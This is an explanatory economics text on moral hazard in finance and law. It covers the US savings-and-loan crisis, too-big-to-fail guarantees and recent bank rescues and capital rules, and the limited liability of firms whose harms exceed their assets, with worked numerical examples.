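Their model compares the most that the thrift could be worth if its owners ran it honestly with the most that they can take out now through dividends, salaries and other payments. If the thrift is worth 5 and they can take out 8, they will take the 8 and let it fail. From then on, they care only about increasing what they can take. They will accept an investment that loses 50 in the future if it lets them withdraw 1 more today, because someone else bears the loss. A gambler would refuse that investment because it offers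 no chance of a large gain.

How much owners can take out depends on the rules for measuring profits, and the FDIC gives an example of how thrifts could create reported profits. A developer asks for $1 million for two years. The thrift charges 12 per cent interest a year and a fee of 4 per cent, or $280,000 in total. It lends the developer $1.28 million and pays itself the $280,000 from the loan. It can record the fee as income immediately, and the developer has no payments to miss during the two years that might reveal trouble. The thrift can then use depositors' cash to pay dividends based on its reported profits. At the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

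Such a loan would look much the same in the accounts of a gambler and a looter. Both would want to grow quickly and lend to developers. Careless lending is a better clue to looting, because a gambler needs some projects to succeed and so has a reason to check them. Some thrifts paid out whole loans in advance and never checked whether anyone was building. But inexperienced lenders did this too, and the new owners included dentists who had never run a financial institution. The clearest sign is where the cash went, because a gambler who hopes to save the thrift has reason to leave money in it, while a looter has to get the money out before the thrift closes.

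Lincoln Savings, in California, is the best-known case. American Continental, a property company run by Charles Keating, bought it in 1984 for about $51 million. Regulators seized it in April 1989, and a federal judge, Stanley Sporkin, upheld the seizure the following year. In one deal he examined, Lincoln sold about 1,000 acres of Arizona desert for $14 million and recorded a profit of about $11 million. The buyer's down payment came from a developer who was borrowing about $20 million from Lincoln, so Lincoln had in effect helped to fund the purchase.

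A sale like this doesn't make a thrift solvent. It might still appeal to a gambler, because false profits can keep regulators away while he waits for real ones. But Lincoln's profits also justified payments to its parent. Under a tax-sharing agreement, Lincoln sent American Continental about $94 million, largely for taxes that the parent did not have to pay at the time. Sporkin called its officials' conduct looting.

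Lincoln also gambled, holding junk bonds, company shares and undeveloped land, any of which could have risen in value. Its failure cost taxpayers roughly $3 billion, many times more than the $94 million its owners took out. This fits Akerlof and Romer's point that looters will destroy a great deal of value to extract a little, so the amount owners took out is a poor guide to how much looting cost.

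Nobody knows how many thrifts had owners like this. The FDIC says most were not riddled with fraud, and Benston and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever establish how much illegal conduct had cost. Looting is also a broader category than fraud, because lax accounting rules made some of the payments legal.

### How much of the cost gambling explains

Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, while the final cost was $160 billion. Some of the increase would have occurred even without gambling, because an insolvent thrift has to pay interest on deposits that no longer have assets behind them. At 9 per cent a year, a $25 billion shortfall grows to about $42 billion in six years.

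The slump in the Southwest accounts for another part. Thrifts had lent heavily on property there, and many careful lenders would have lost money when oil prices fell. Tax changes in 1981 had encouraged developers to build, and further changes in 1986 made many of their projects unprofitable. But the slump was partly tied to the gambling, because thrifts' loans had paid for much of the overbuilding. The slump also cannot explain Empire's failure, which came two years before oil prices collapsed.

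Brewer and Mondschean report that the Congressional Budget Office attributed more than half of its $127 billion figure to the government's failure to close thrifts as soon as they were insolvent on their books. That share, at least $64 billion, covers all the costs of delay, including interest on the original shortfall, losses from the slump, and bad loans by honest managers, as well as gambling and looting. It leaves out the losses of thrifts that gambled while they were still solvent on paper.

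Mutual savings banks had the same mismatch between long mortgages and short deposits as the thrifts, and many became insolvent at the same time. Their insurer, the FDIC, also let some of them stay open, but it had enough money to close the worst and it restricted the growth of the rest. The eventual cost was tiny compared with that of the thrifts. The comparison isn't perfect, since savings banks were fewer and many were in other parts of the country, but it suggests that forbearance does most harm when insolvent institutions can also grow and choose their own risks.

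*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) finds that distressed banks do not usually gamble when they get the chance. It covers American banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014, periods that each included a crisis. On average, distressed banks made fewer new loans, cut their dividends, raised new capital and lowered the interest they offered depositors. Regulation differed considerably between the two periods, but the banks cut back to a similar extent in both, so supervision was probably not the only reason. Managers may also have cut back because they feared for their jobs.

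This finding agrees with the evidence from the Southeast and is a strong argument against assuming that every insolvent bank will gamble. It is weaker evidence about the total cost of the thrift crisis, because banks were better supervised than thrifts and the average bank is a poor guide to the few that behaved worst. If nine out of ten distressed thrifts shrink and the tenth grows twentyfold, as Empire did, the tenth can easily cause most of the losses.

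No study has separated the cost of gambling from the cost of looting, or either from the cost of bad luck and bad judgement. The original shortfall and the interest on it could account for about a quarter of the $160 billion, and the slump and inexperienced lending could account for another large share. A reasonable guess is that gambling and looting together cost tens of billions of dollars, but less than half the total.

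## Too big to fail: guarantees that no one has signed

American deposit insurance covers an account only up to a fixed limit, and no law promises to repay the holders of a bank's bonds. Lenders to a very large bank may still expect the government to repay them if the bank fails, because its failure would do so much damage elsewhere. Economists call this expected rescue an implicit guarantee. The economist Darrell Duffie thinks creditors lent to the largest financial firms before 2008 at barely above the risk-free rate because they believed the government would not let those firms fail. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, there was no safe way to wind up a firm of its size, and the losses spread.

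A government can charge a premium for a written guarantee and attach conditions to it, as with deposit insurance. A bank pays no premium for an implicit guarantee, and nobody knows beforehand exactly whom it covers.

### How a rescue of creditors pays the owners

The bank from the earlier example again has assets of 100 and debts of 95 due in one year, at an interest rate of zero, but its lenders are now uninsured bondholders who can see how risky its assets are. They believe the government would cover their losses in three failures out of four.

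| Volatility of assets | Value of lenders' possible loss, no rescue expected | Interest rate, no rescue expected | Value of lenders' possible loss, rescue expected | Interest rate, rescue expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 15% | 3.67 | 4.0% | 0.92 | 1.0% |

The expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper at either level of risk. It also makes the interest rate respond less to risk. Moving to the riskier assets raises the rate by 3.6 percentage points if lenders expect no rescue, but by only 0.9 points if they do. Lenders who expect a rescue stand to lose much less, so they have less reason to find out what the bank owns.

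The owners get nothing when the bank fails, even if the government repays its lenders. They benefit from the expected rescue earlier, when the bank sells its bonds. Switching to the riskier assets adds 3.28 to the value of their equity. Lenders who expect no rescue pay 3.28 less for the bonds, which cancels that gain. Lenders who expect a rescue pay only 0.82 less, so the owners are 2.46 better off.

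A government that rescues the owners too removes another restraint on risk-taking. If the bank has a franchise value of 20 and its owners lose it in every failure, the riskier assets cost them 4.7 on average, as before. That is more than the 2.46 they gain, so they keep the safer assets. But if the owners keep the bank after each rescue, they lose the franchise only in the one failure in four where the government does not step in. Their expected loss falls to 1.2, which is less than their gain, so they choose the riskier assets.

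Rescues have differed in how they treated shareholders. In 1984 the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor of Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, while its shareholders lost nearly everything. In 2008 and 2009 the American government bought preferred shares in hundreds of banks, and most of the banks' existing shareholders kept their stakes.

### What investors paid for the guarantee

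In 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Congress that some banks were too big to fail and that the government would protect all their deposits. Newspapers identified eleven such banks. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that shares in the banks believed to be covered rose, while shares in other banks fell. The effect varied with a bank's size and solvency.

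The statement offered shareholders nothing directly, so their gain supports the argument that owners profit from a promise to creditors. Investors were also guessing at the statement's scope. O'Hara and Shaw showed that share prices responded to the policy the *Wall Street Journal* had described, which differed from the one the Comptroller intended.

Banks also seem to have paid to become large enough to be rescued. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. Buyers paid at least $15 billion extra for deals that took them past the sizes commonly associated with being too big to fail. Some of that premium may have reflected other advantages of size, or managers' wish to run a bigger company.

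Bond prices give a more direct measure. The spread on a bond is the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond. A large bank might pay a small spread because it is well diversified or because its bonds are easy to sell, so a low spread alone does not prove that investors expect a rescue. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, in *The End of Market Discipline?*, therefore asked how much spreads rose with a firm's risk. Using American bonds traded from 1990 to 2020, they found that before the reforms that followed the crisis, the spreads of large financial firms responded less to risk than those of either small financial firms or large non-financial companies. If size alone had reassured investors, the spreads of large non-financial companies should have been just as unresponsive to risk.

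Anginer (2014) told the United States Senate that, according to this research, the guarantee lowered the largest institutions' borrowing costs by an average of about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) a year between 1990 and 2012, and by more than 100 basis points in 2009. This advantage was worth about $30 billion in an average year and more than $150 billion in 2009.

European estimates look much smaller. In *Market-based estimates of implicit government guarantees in European financial institutions*, Zhao compared the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on banks' senior and subordinated debt. Subordinated debt ranks lower in a failure, and a government is less likely to protect it. Zhao estimated the guarantee at about 1 basis point before the crisis and 25 during it, with a few institutions receiving much of the total. This method could miss part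 of the subsidy if investors expect a government to rescue both kinds of debt, because the guarantee would then lower both swap prices.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, reviewed many such estimates and found possible weaknesses in the methods of all of them. The dollar totals deserve particular caution. The evidence that investors charged large financial firms less for added risk is stronger, because it does not depend on assuming that large and small banks should pay the same rate.

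### Rescues that come only when many banks fail

A government may be willing to let one bank fail but not the whole industry. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) looked for evidence of such a guarantee for the sector in the prices of put options. An investor could buy separate puts on each large bank's shares or one put on an index of the whole financial sector.

Suppose an index is the average of two banks' share prices, both at 100, and put options let investors sell at 60. If one bank's shares fall to 20 and the other's stay at 100, the put on the fallen bank pays 40. The index falls only to 60, so a put on the index pays nothing. If both banks fall to 20, separate puts and index puts pay the same. Index puts should therefore be cheaper than separate puts, but the difference should shrink when investors expect the banks to fall together.

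The difference grew in the crisis even though bank shares moved more closely together. For puts that covered only very large falls, Kelly and colleagues found that it rose from 0.8 cents per dollar insured before the crisis to 3.8 cents during it. It peaked at 12.5 cents, or 70 per cent of the price of the index put. Investors apparently thought the government might let any one bank's shares become worthless but would stop the whole sector from falling that far.

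These options insure shares, so the result is about support for shareholders, while the bond studies measure support for creditors. In a 2011 version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues used a model of financial disasters to estimate that the guarantee made up as much as half of the sector's value during the crisis. That estimate is much less certain than the option prices because it depends on how the model describes disasters that rarely happen.

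A guarantee of this kind gives banks a reason to take the same risks as each other. Suppose two banks can each lend to property developers or to farmers. Either kind of lending fails one year in ten, and the two fail independently. If only one bank fails, the government lets it close and its owners lose 50. If both fail, the government steps in and each bank's owners lose only 10.

If the banks choose different kinds of lending, each has a 9 per cent chance of failing alone and a 1 per cent chance of failing with its rival, for an expected loss of 4.6. If they make the same kind of loan, they fail only together, and each has an expected loss of 1. Each would therefore give up as much as 3.6 a year in profit to copy its rival. Copying leaves each bank's chance of failure at 10 per cent but raises the chance that both fail at once from 1 to 10 per cent.

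Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, explain why a government would rescue banks it never promised to rescue. In their model, banks choose how much to rely on short-term debt while holding long-term assets. In a crisis, the authorities can help by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, including firms that do not need help. In an earlier version, Farhi and Tirole note that the harm from such a policy is largely fixed, while the benefit grows with the amount of debt that needs support. A cut that is not worth making for one reckless bank may therefore be worth making for fifty.

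A bank that stays cautious while its rivals borrow short-term forgoes profit in good years and gets little from a rescue in bad ones. The more its rivals borrow this way, the more certain the rescue becomes and the more the bank gains by joining them. A central bank could promise never to help, but once most banks are in trouble it would do better to break the promise, and the banks know that. Farhi and Tirole propose acting earlier, by requiring banks to hold a minimum of assets they can sell quickly and by checking the quality of those assets.

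The option prices show that investors expected a collective rescue, as the theory assumes, but not that banks copied one another to get one. Banks also crowd into the same loans because they see the same opportunities and make the same mistakes.

### Do guaranteed banks take more risk?

A guarantee can make a bank either more or less cautious. As a column on VoxEU explains, the guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, which raises the bank's franchise value and gives its owners more to lose. We need evidence to tell which effect is larger, and Germany provided an unusually good test.

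In 2001, a legal challenge led to the removal of the public guarantee that German savings banks had in law. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) used data from 1996 to 2006 to study how the banks' lending changed. The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. In a 2012 version, Gropp and colleagues report that the average borrower's Z-score, which is higher for firms further from bankruptcy, rose by 7.7 per cent, while the average loan shrank by 17.5 per cent. The remaining customers paid more for their loans even though they were safer. Gropp and colleagues had earlier estimated this increase at 46 basis points.

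In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking*, a control group of German banks that never had the guarantee showed none of these changes. This helps to rule out the possibility that a slowing economy made banks choose their borrowers more carefully. The savings banks also moved away from debt whose price depends on the bank's risk, which suggests they expected lenders to start scrutinizing that risk. The move may have spared them some of that scrutiny.

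*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It finds that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose because of their ties to the Landesbanken, large regional banks that had also lost their guarantees, not because lenders were watching the savings banks more closely. Higher costs reduced the savings banks' franchise value, and they took more risk. Gropp and colleagues could match banks to individual borrowers, so their evidence on who lost credit is strong. But the dispute means that removing a guarantee may not make a bank safer if it also destroys much of what the owners have to lose.

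Under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the American rescue of 2008, the government put money into more than 700 firms. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) used banks' applications to the programme to study its effect, and found that banks that received money then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities.

The capital ratios that regulators usually rely on did not show the change, because they weight assets by class. Under the rules of the time, most home mortgages counted at half their value, however likely the borrower was to default. A bank could therefore replace safe mortgages with risky ones, earn more interest and report the same ratio. The rescued banks reported better ratios, but their shares became more volatile and their risk of default rose. Their average beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market, rose from 0.80 in 2008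 to 1.01 in 2009, according to a presentation of *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*. A bank with less debt should have a lower beta if its assets stay the same.

This test concerns a rescue that left owners in place, so it is weaker evidence about banks where only creditors expect help. It also left out the largest banks. Esade's *Risky business* describes a study by Del Viva and colleagues that covered a much longer period, from 1980 to 2014, and also found that bailouts encouraged risk. The rescued banks' shares came to resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain.

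*Do "Too-Big-to-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk?* (2014) looks instead at the help banks can expect before any rescue, using a rating agency's assessment of how much government support each bank could count on. When that assessment rose by one notch, the share of the bank's loans in trouble rose by about 0.2 percentage points, an increase of 8 per cent for the average bank. The effect grew over time and was still present two years later. An agency might raise its assessment because a bank is already in difficulty, which would produce some of this pattern. Even so, most of these studies find that support increases risk moderately.

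### The case that the subsidy has become small

Governments responded to the crisis by requiring large banks to hold more capital and by preparing to make creditors bear losses through a procedure called bail-in. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 80, long-term bonds of 12 and equity of 8, and then loses 10. Regulators cancel the old shares and give the bondholders new ones in place of their bonds. The bank now has assets of 90 and owes only its deposits of 80. It can stay open without public money, and the bondholders, who had lent 12, own equity worth 10. If investors believe regulators will do this, they should charge for the risk when they lend.

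Lenders do now seem to charge big banks more. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) studied American banks that regulators classify as globally systemically important because their failure could harm the world's financial system. At a given risk of insolvency, these banks paid about 170 per cent more for wholesale debt (money from investors and other institutions) after the crisis than before it. According to the Australian National University, where two of the three economists work, the data run from 2001 to 2022, and the likelihood that the government would not bail out such a bank if it became insolvent more than doubled.

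The spread on a bank's debt can indicate how likely its creditors think a rescue is. In an invented example, a bank has a 2 per cent chance of insolvency each year, and its creditors would then lose half their money without a rescue. If they expect no rescue, they need a spread of 1 per cent a year to cover the expected loss. If they think a rescue is 70 per cent likely, they need only 0.3 per cent. If they lower that estimate to 20 per cent, they need 0.8 per cent, which is 167 per cent more.

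The calculation's conclusion depends on its estimate of the risk of insolvency. Lenders in 2005 may have charged little because they underestimated how much a failed bank could cost them. If they raised their estimates after the crisis, spreads would have risen even with no change in the chance of a rescue. Berndt and colleagues, however, call lower expectations of a bailout "the simplest explanation of the data". The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, quotes that passage and argues that the perception of a guarantee has faded.

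Acharya and colleagues also found that spreads had been less sensitive to risk at larger financial firms, but that this difference disappeared after 2012. Investors could have begun to expect rescues for smaller firms too, but given the higher costs that Berndt and colleagues found, it is more likely that the large firms lost their advantage. The subsidy to the biggest American banks in ordinary times is probably much smaller than it was before 2008. It would be risky to assume the same for a crisis, since Anginer estimated that the advantage in 2009 was more than three times its average.

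### The rescues of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and was not on the list of globally important banks. It had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Two days later the government promised to repay all its depositors in full, but did not extend the promise to shareholders or unsecured bondholders.

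The run is evidence that the bank's depositors had not been counting on a rescue, because people certain of repayment have no need to rush to withdraw their money. The guarantee therefore cannot have been the main reason they left so much money there. But large depositors elsewhere have since had more reason to expect help, even at banks far smaller than those the reforms were meant for.

The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to any eligible bank against government-backed bonds at face value, although many were worth less in the market. This offer is close to the broad support in Farhi and Tirole's model. A bank that had bought many long-term bonds could make more use of it than one that had avoided them.

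Credit Suisse was a harder test because it was on the global list and Swiss regulators had planned a bail-in if it failed. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, which Anews' *Swiss upper house backs tougher capital requirements for UBS* (2026) calls an emergency government-backed takeover. Holders of about 16 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 bonds, which exist to absorb losses before a bank fails, lost everything. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, a small fraction of their stake's former value, and ordinary bondholders lost nothing.

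In both cases owners lost most or all of their money, so owners still have much of their reason to fear failure. But officials protected the lenders most likely to withdraw their money, and in Switzerland they also protected the bondholders whose losses were supposed to pay for a bail-in. These protections weaken confidence in the reforms but do not contradict Berndt and colleagues, who studied different banks. No globally important American bank has failed since the crisis, so nobody has tested what the creditors of such a bank would lose.

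### New rules in Switzerland and the United States

The purchase solved one Swiss problem by creating a larger bank, and no Swiss rival could take over UBS if it failed. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, decided that combining the two banks had created obstacles to winding up UBS, and suspended its yearly approval of the bank's recovery and emergency plans (FINMA 2024). A year later FINMA (2025) still considered a bail-in of UBS feasible, but said the emergency plan could not be carried out and the authorities needed new legal powers. FINMA has since approved the recovery plan, according to its *Recovery and resolution*.

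The Swiss government also wants UBS's shareholders to bear more of any loss abroad. It proposed that UBS back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with common equity, the shareholders' own money. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90 per cent instead. If a subsidiary were worth 50, shareholders would then bear the first 45 of losses before UBS's lenders lost anything. UBS estimates that it would need about $16 billion more capital.

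Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS* reports that a lower-house committee backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12 in November. The full chamber's debate is set for 16 December, according to *UBS Aktie vor dem Showdown am 16. Dezember*. Artisan Partners, an American fund manager, has urged UBS to leave Switzerland and claims the rules could cost shareholders $36 billion. Some of any such loss would be a real cost of raising capital, but some could be the value of a guarantee that shareholders now get for free.

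American regulators are moving the other way. A 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by as much as 20 per cent, but the proposals of March 2026 would cut them by about 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress in December that she expected final rules by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve is also revising the surcharge that requires the most important banks to hold extra capital, which partly offsets the benefit they get from the implicit guarantee. Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support a change in how the surcharge formula treats short-term funding, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America object.

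In September the Federal Reserve (2026) also changed its yearly stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results when setting that bank's capital requirement. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects this and related changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without changing their total much. Fed board member Michael Barr voted against the changes and said they would significantly weaken the test.

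A 5 per cent cut in capital would by itself increase the incentive only modestly. For a bank with 10 of owners' money behind assets of 100, and asset volatility of 15 per cent, a full guarantee of its debts is worth 2.02. Reducing the owners' money to 9.5 raises that to 2.16, while the 20 per cent increase in the earlier plan would have lowered it to 1.54. The estimates of a small subsidy come from years when capital requirements were rising or already high, so they cannot show whether creditors would stay as wary under looser rules.

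## When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Lenders and deposit insurers can set terms to protect themselves against a firm that gambles. The people it may injure by accident usually have no dealings with it beforehand, so they depend on the law to set terms for them.

A negligently driven taxi severely injured John Walkovszky as he walked down a New York street. As Verstein recounts in *Incorporating Responsibility* (2024), the owners of the twenty-cab fleet had divided it among ten companies and continually paid the income out to investors. This left the companies with almost nothing to pay Walkovszky, and the court refused to make the principal shareholder pay instead. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable.

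### Why a judgment-proof firm takes too little care

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that a judgment-proof firm has too little reason to take care, too much reason to enter a dangerous business, and little reason to insure against the harm it may do.

Suppose a firm worth 10 might cause an accident that does 100 of damage. It can spend money on care to make the accident less likely, and if the accident happens, it must pay for the damage up to the value of its assets.

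| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Average cost to everyone | Average cost to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.0 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2% | 5.0 | 3.14 |
| 4.5 | 1% | 5.5 | 4.56 |

The total cost to everyone, which is the spending on care plus the average damage, is lowest when the firm spends 3. But the owners can lose only what the firm has left, so their cost is lowest when they spend nothing. With these numbers, spending even 1 is worthwhile to the owners only if the firm has assets of at least 19, and they will spend 3 only if it has at least about 66.

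A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, works somewhat better. If courts treat spending 3 as proper care, a firm worth 41 or more will spend it, because doing so frees the firm from liability. The owners of the firm worth 10 still do better by spending nothing, since they keep 9 on average instead of the 7 left after paying for proper care.

The firm may also do work that is not worth doing. Suppose the work earns 4, which the owners take out before any accident happens. Even with the best level of care, it costs everyone together 5 on average, more than it earns. The owners still expect to gain 3 by doing it carelessly, while everyone together loses 6.

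Dividing a company up can weaken the incentive to spend on care. A single firm worth 100 would spend 3 on care. If its owners split it into ten companies worth 10 each, any of which could cause the same accident, none of the ten would spend anything. Paying out profits has a similar effect, and courts rarely question a dividend from a company that looks solvent. Verstein writes that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, distributed $11 billion to its owners and is now bankrupt with no hope of paying its debts.

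Lenders do not protect the victims either. Simkovic gives the example of a company with $50 million of equity and $50 million of debt. Its lenders care about events that could reduce its value from $50 million to zero, but they lose nothing more if those events also poison a town. They may even accept looser covenants for higher interest, and so share the profit from risks that fall on strangers.

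A firm can benefit from being judgment-proof without going bankrupt. Simkovic points out that victims and regulators may settle for less, or not sue at all, if a full judgment would push the firm into insolvency and leave them unable to collect it.

### Making shareholders or controllers pay

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for a company's accidents in proportion to their holdings. If a firm worth 10 caused damage of 100, 90 would be left unpaid, and someone with 1 per cent of the shares would owe 0.9. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, accepts that under this rule small investors could still spread their money over many companies and would not have to monitor one another's wealth.

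Collecting the money would be difficult, because a claim against a large company might require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. Investors could also avoid the rule. According to Simkovic, Joseph Grundfest expected companies to replace shares with debt that paid similar returns, and to pay people with no assets to hold whatever securities still carried liability. Foreign investors could be hard to identify and sue.

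Simkovic thinks critics exaggerate the problem of foreign investors, because governments already share much of the necessary information in their efforts to stop tax evasion and money laundering. To prevent companies from relabelling shares as debt, he suggests that a proportional rule cover lenders too. Someone who held 10 per cent of a firm's total value for 20 per cent of the time it was causing harm would owe 2 per cent of the unpaid damages. But he concedes that investors would find other ways round the rule, such as leasing equipment to a firm instead of lending it the money to buy it.

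Defenders of limited liability also warn that investors would stop funding useful businesses without it, but there is little evidence on this. Simkovic cites Weinstein's studies of California companies and American Express, neither of which found that shareholders gained much from the move to limited liability. This suggests capital markets might still function with some shareholder liability, though companies today could face much larger accident claims than those companies did.

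*A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Mendelson, 2002) argued that a proportional rule would be too weak against a shareholder who runs the company, because she can often take more than her share of the benefits. Suppose a project earns 4 and causes unpaid damage of 6 on average. A shareholder with 30 per cent of the company takes 2 of the earnings through a contract with another business she owns, then 0.6 as her share of the rest. Under the proportional rule she owes only 1.8 of the damage, so she gains 0.8 from a project that loses 2 overall.

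Mendelson would therefore make any shareholder able to control a company fully responsible for damages that the company cannot pay. Small shareholders would keep their limited liability. She acknowledged that this could discourage useful activities for which no insurance is available.

LoPucki's proposal builds on hers. Under a federal statute, whoever actually controlled a company at the time of a wrongful act would be liable for the damage, whether or not that person held shares. Victims could usually recover from the controller in one lawsuit. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. LoPucki also proposes diplomatic sanctions against countries that shield controllers.

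This is easier to enforce than proportional liability, and it deals directly with a parent company that puts a dangerous plant in a subsidiary with few assets. It is less effective against a large public company with many small shareholders, which may have no outside controller to sue. Wealthy owners would also have reason to exercise control in ways that are hard to prove in court. If the damage is large enough, a controller can also be unable to pay.

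Verstein would make the state that chartered a company compensate victims when the company could not. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from registering companies, and he argues that it would design better rules if it bore this liability. It might require insurance, for example, or charge dangerous companies more. The plan would compensate victims, but companies would become more careful only if the state made them.

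### Where the figure of $4.3 trillion comes from

LoPucki cites what he calls Simkovic's conservative estimate that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about 20 per cent of American GDP. He believes the true figure is probably much higher. The abstract of his article treats the $4.3 trillion as the cost of limited liability, and suggests that limited liability may be the largest single drag on the American economy.

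Simkovic took the figure from Ralph Estes, an accountant who in the mid-1990s added up the costs that American businesses imposed on society and did not pay for. Estes's total was $2.618 trillion in 1994 dollars, which Simkovic adjusted for inflation to $4.311 trillion for 2017.

Estes measured externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a decision and are not reflected in its price. A solvent company that pollutes because the law allows it also creates an externality, but limited liability has little to do with it. Estes included all businesses, even those whose owners have unlimited liability. About $1.2 trillion of his total, or 46 per cent, came from price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising, and Simkovic says that counting monopoly prices perhaps stretches the meaning of externalization. Adjusting the total only for inflation also assumes that workplaces, products and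 factories were as safe in 2017 as in 1994.

Simkovic also gives a lower total of $897 billion in 2017 dollars, or between 4 and 5 per cent of GDP, from a 1999 book by David Korten. It covers only cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace accidents and workplace cancer. It is hardly an independent check, because both totals include the same $274.7 billion for deaths from workplace cancer. It also does not separate the harm that limited liability causes from the rest.

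A proper estimate would compare the harm firms do now with the harm they would do if their owners had to pay for all of it. Neither total measures this difference. Simkovic was more careful than LoPucki's summary suggests. He used the figures only to argue that the problem was large enough to deserve attention, and said that would be true even if Estes's total were five times too high. The cost of limited liability may well be large, but nobody has shown that it is close to a fifth of the economy.

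### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

Changes in the law give better evidence than these totals, because they show how firms behave when their owners have more or less to lose. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater unless someone plugs it. If its operator goes bankrupt before plugging it, the well becomes an orphan and the state has to deal with it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or a similar guarantee to provide money if the operator did not meet its obligations. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, insurers base their premiums on an operator's finances and safety record.

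Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by using its staggered start. From March 2002, each operator had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, and the state had already assigned the renewal months. For a year, therefore, some operators had bonds while similar ones did not yet need them.

The requirement raised the share of operators leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. The online appendix to Boomhower's paper gives estimates by size of firm, for years that run from March to February:

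| Size of operator | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The number of wells orphaned by departing operators fell from about 16 a month to about 3. In Boomhower's estimate that gives larger operators more weight, orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 per cent. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

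The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Many of the records do not identify the operator, so Boomhower could only compare the whole state before and after the law. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51 per cent. He also found that the other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mainly procedural.

The law led the smallest four-fifths of operators to cut their output by about 5 per cent, and many small-business owners to leave the industry. Statewide production probably fell by much less, since most of these operators had revenue below about $1 million a year and larger firms took over many of their wells. Some of the lost production came from expensive wells whose total cost to society may have exceeded their benefit. But a bond requirement can also exclude a careful operator who has little money, and checking a small operator can cost the insurer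 a lot compared with the expected cost of cleanup.

Boomhower estimated that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage. Plugging and cleaning up a well cost the state an average of $14,300, so operators were leaving serious harm behind to save fairly small sums. He advises caution about the damage figure. Polluted groundwater accounts for $109,000 of it, and that amount depends on a survey of what people would pay to avoid the pollution and a rough estimate of how often orphan wells cause it.

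The bonds did not end the problem. According to Inside Climate News, the city of Midland complained in 2007 that a small company, Heritage Standard, had contaminated groundwater near the city's water source. The state ordered the company to clean up, but Heritage filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and left six orphan wells. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015.

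Owners can also pass a liability to a firm with fewer assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells were especially likely to be transferred to low-value firms. The transferred wells produced similar amounts afterwards but were less likely to be plugged.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a court ruling that, unlike the Texas law, gave some parent companies less to lose. Under the US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others made it pay only in narrow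 cases such as fraud.

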